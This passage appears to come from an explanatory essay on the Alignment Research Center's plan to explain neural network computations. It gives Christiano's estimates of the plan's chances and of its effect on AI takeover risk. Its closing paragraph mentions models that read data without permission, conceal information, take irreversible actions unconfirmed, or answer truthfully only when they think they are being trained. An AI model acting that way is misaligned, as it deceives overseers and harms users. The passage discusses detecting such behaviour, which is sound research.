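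The comparison with mathematics only weakly supports the second bet, because mathematicians can choose problems they have some hope of explaining. ARC has so far failed to explain a network with 432 weights, which is more direct evidence and counts against the bet.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, even for models trained on real-world data, and using them to answer questions that sampling cannot. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These figures are personal judgements. One advantage of the plan is that ARC can recognise if it is failing, and Christiano sees a significant chance that it would do so within 6 to 12 months.

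### Which behaviour counts as aligned

Even a complete explanation of a model's computation would not show whether its behaviour is aligned with what people want. Suppose two users tell an assistant to delete a folder of old files. One has a backup, while the other has forgotten that the folder contains the only copy of their tax records. The assistant may perform the same computation for both, but only the first user gets what they wanted. The difference depends on facts about the users that are not in the model's weights.

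This is a problem for the last step of Christiano's plan. To define a better loss, someone has to decide which differences in the computation matter, and the computation does not determine that. Winer agrees that ARC needs "something to align to" and calls this the most neglected part of its agenda. Winer prefers an AI that leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement, without manipulating that judgement.

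The objection does not affect narrower claims about behaviour that people can specify in advance, such as whether a system read data without permission, concealed information or took an irreversible action without confirmation. If ARC's methods work, they could estimate how often a model would do such things, including on untested inputs. They might also reveal that a model gives true answers only when it believes it is in training. In the example of the deleted folder, they could establish that the assistant always asks before deleting the only copy of a file, which leaves the decision to the user.
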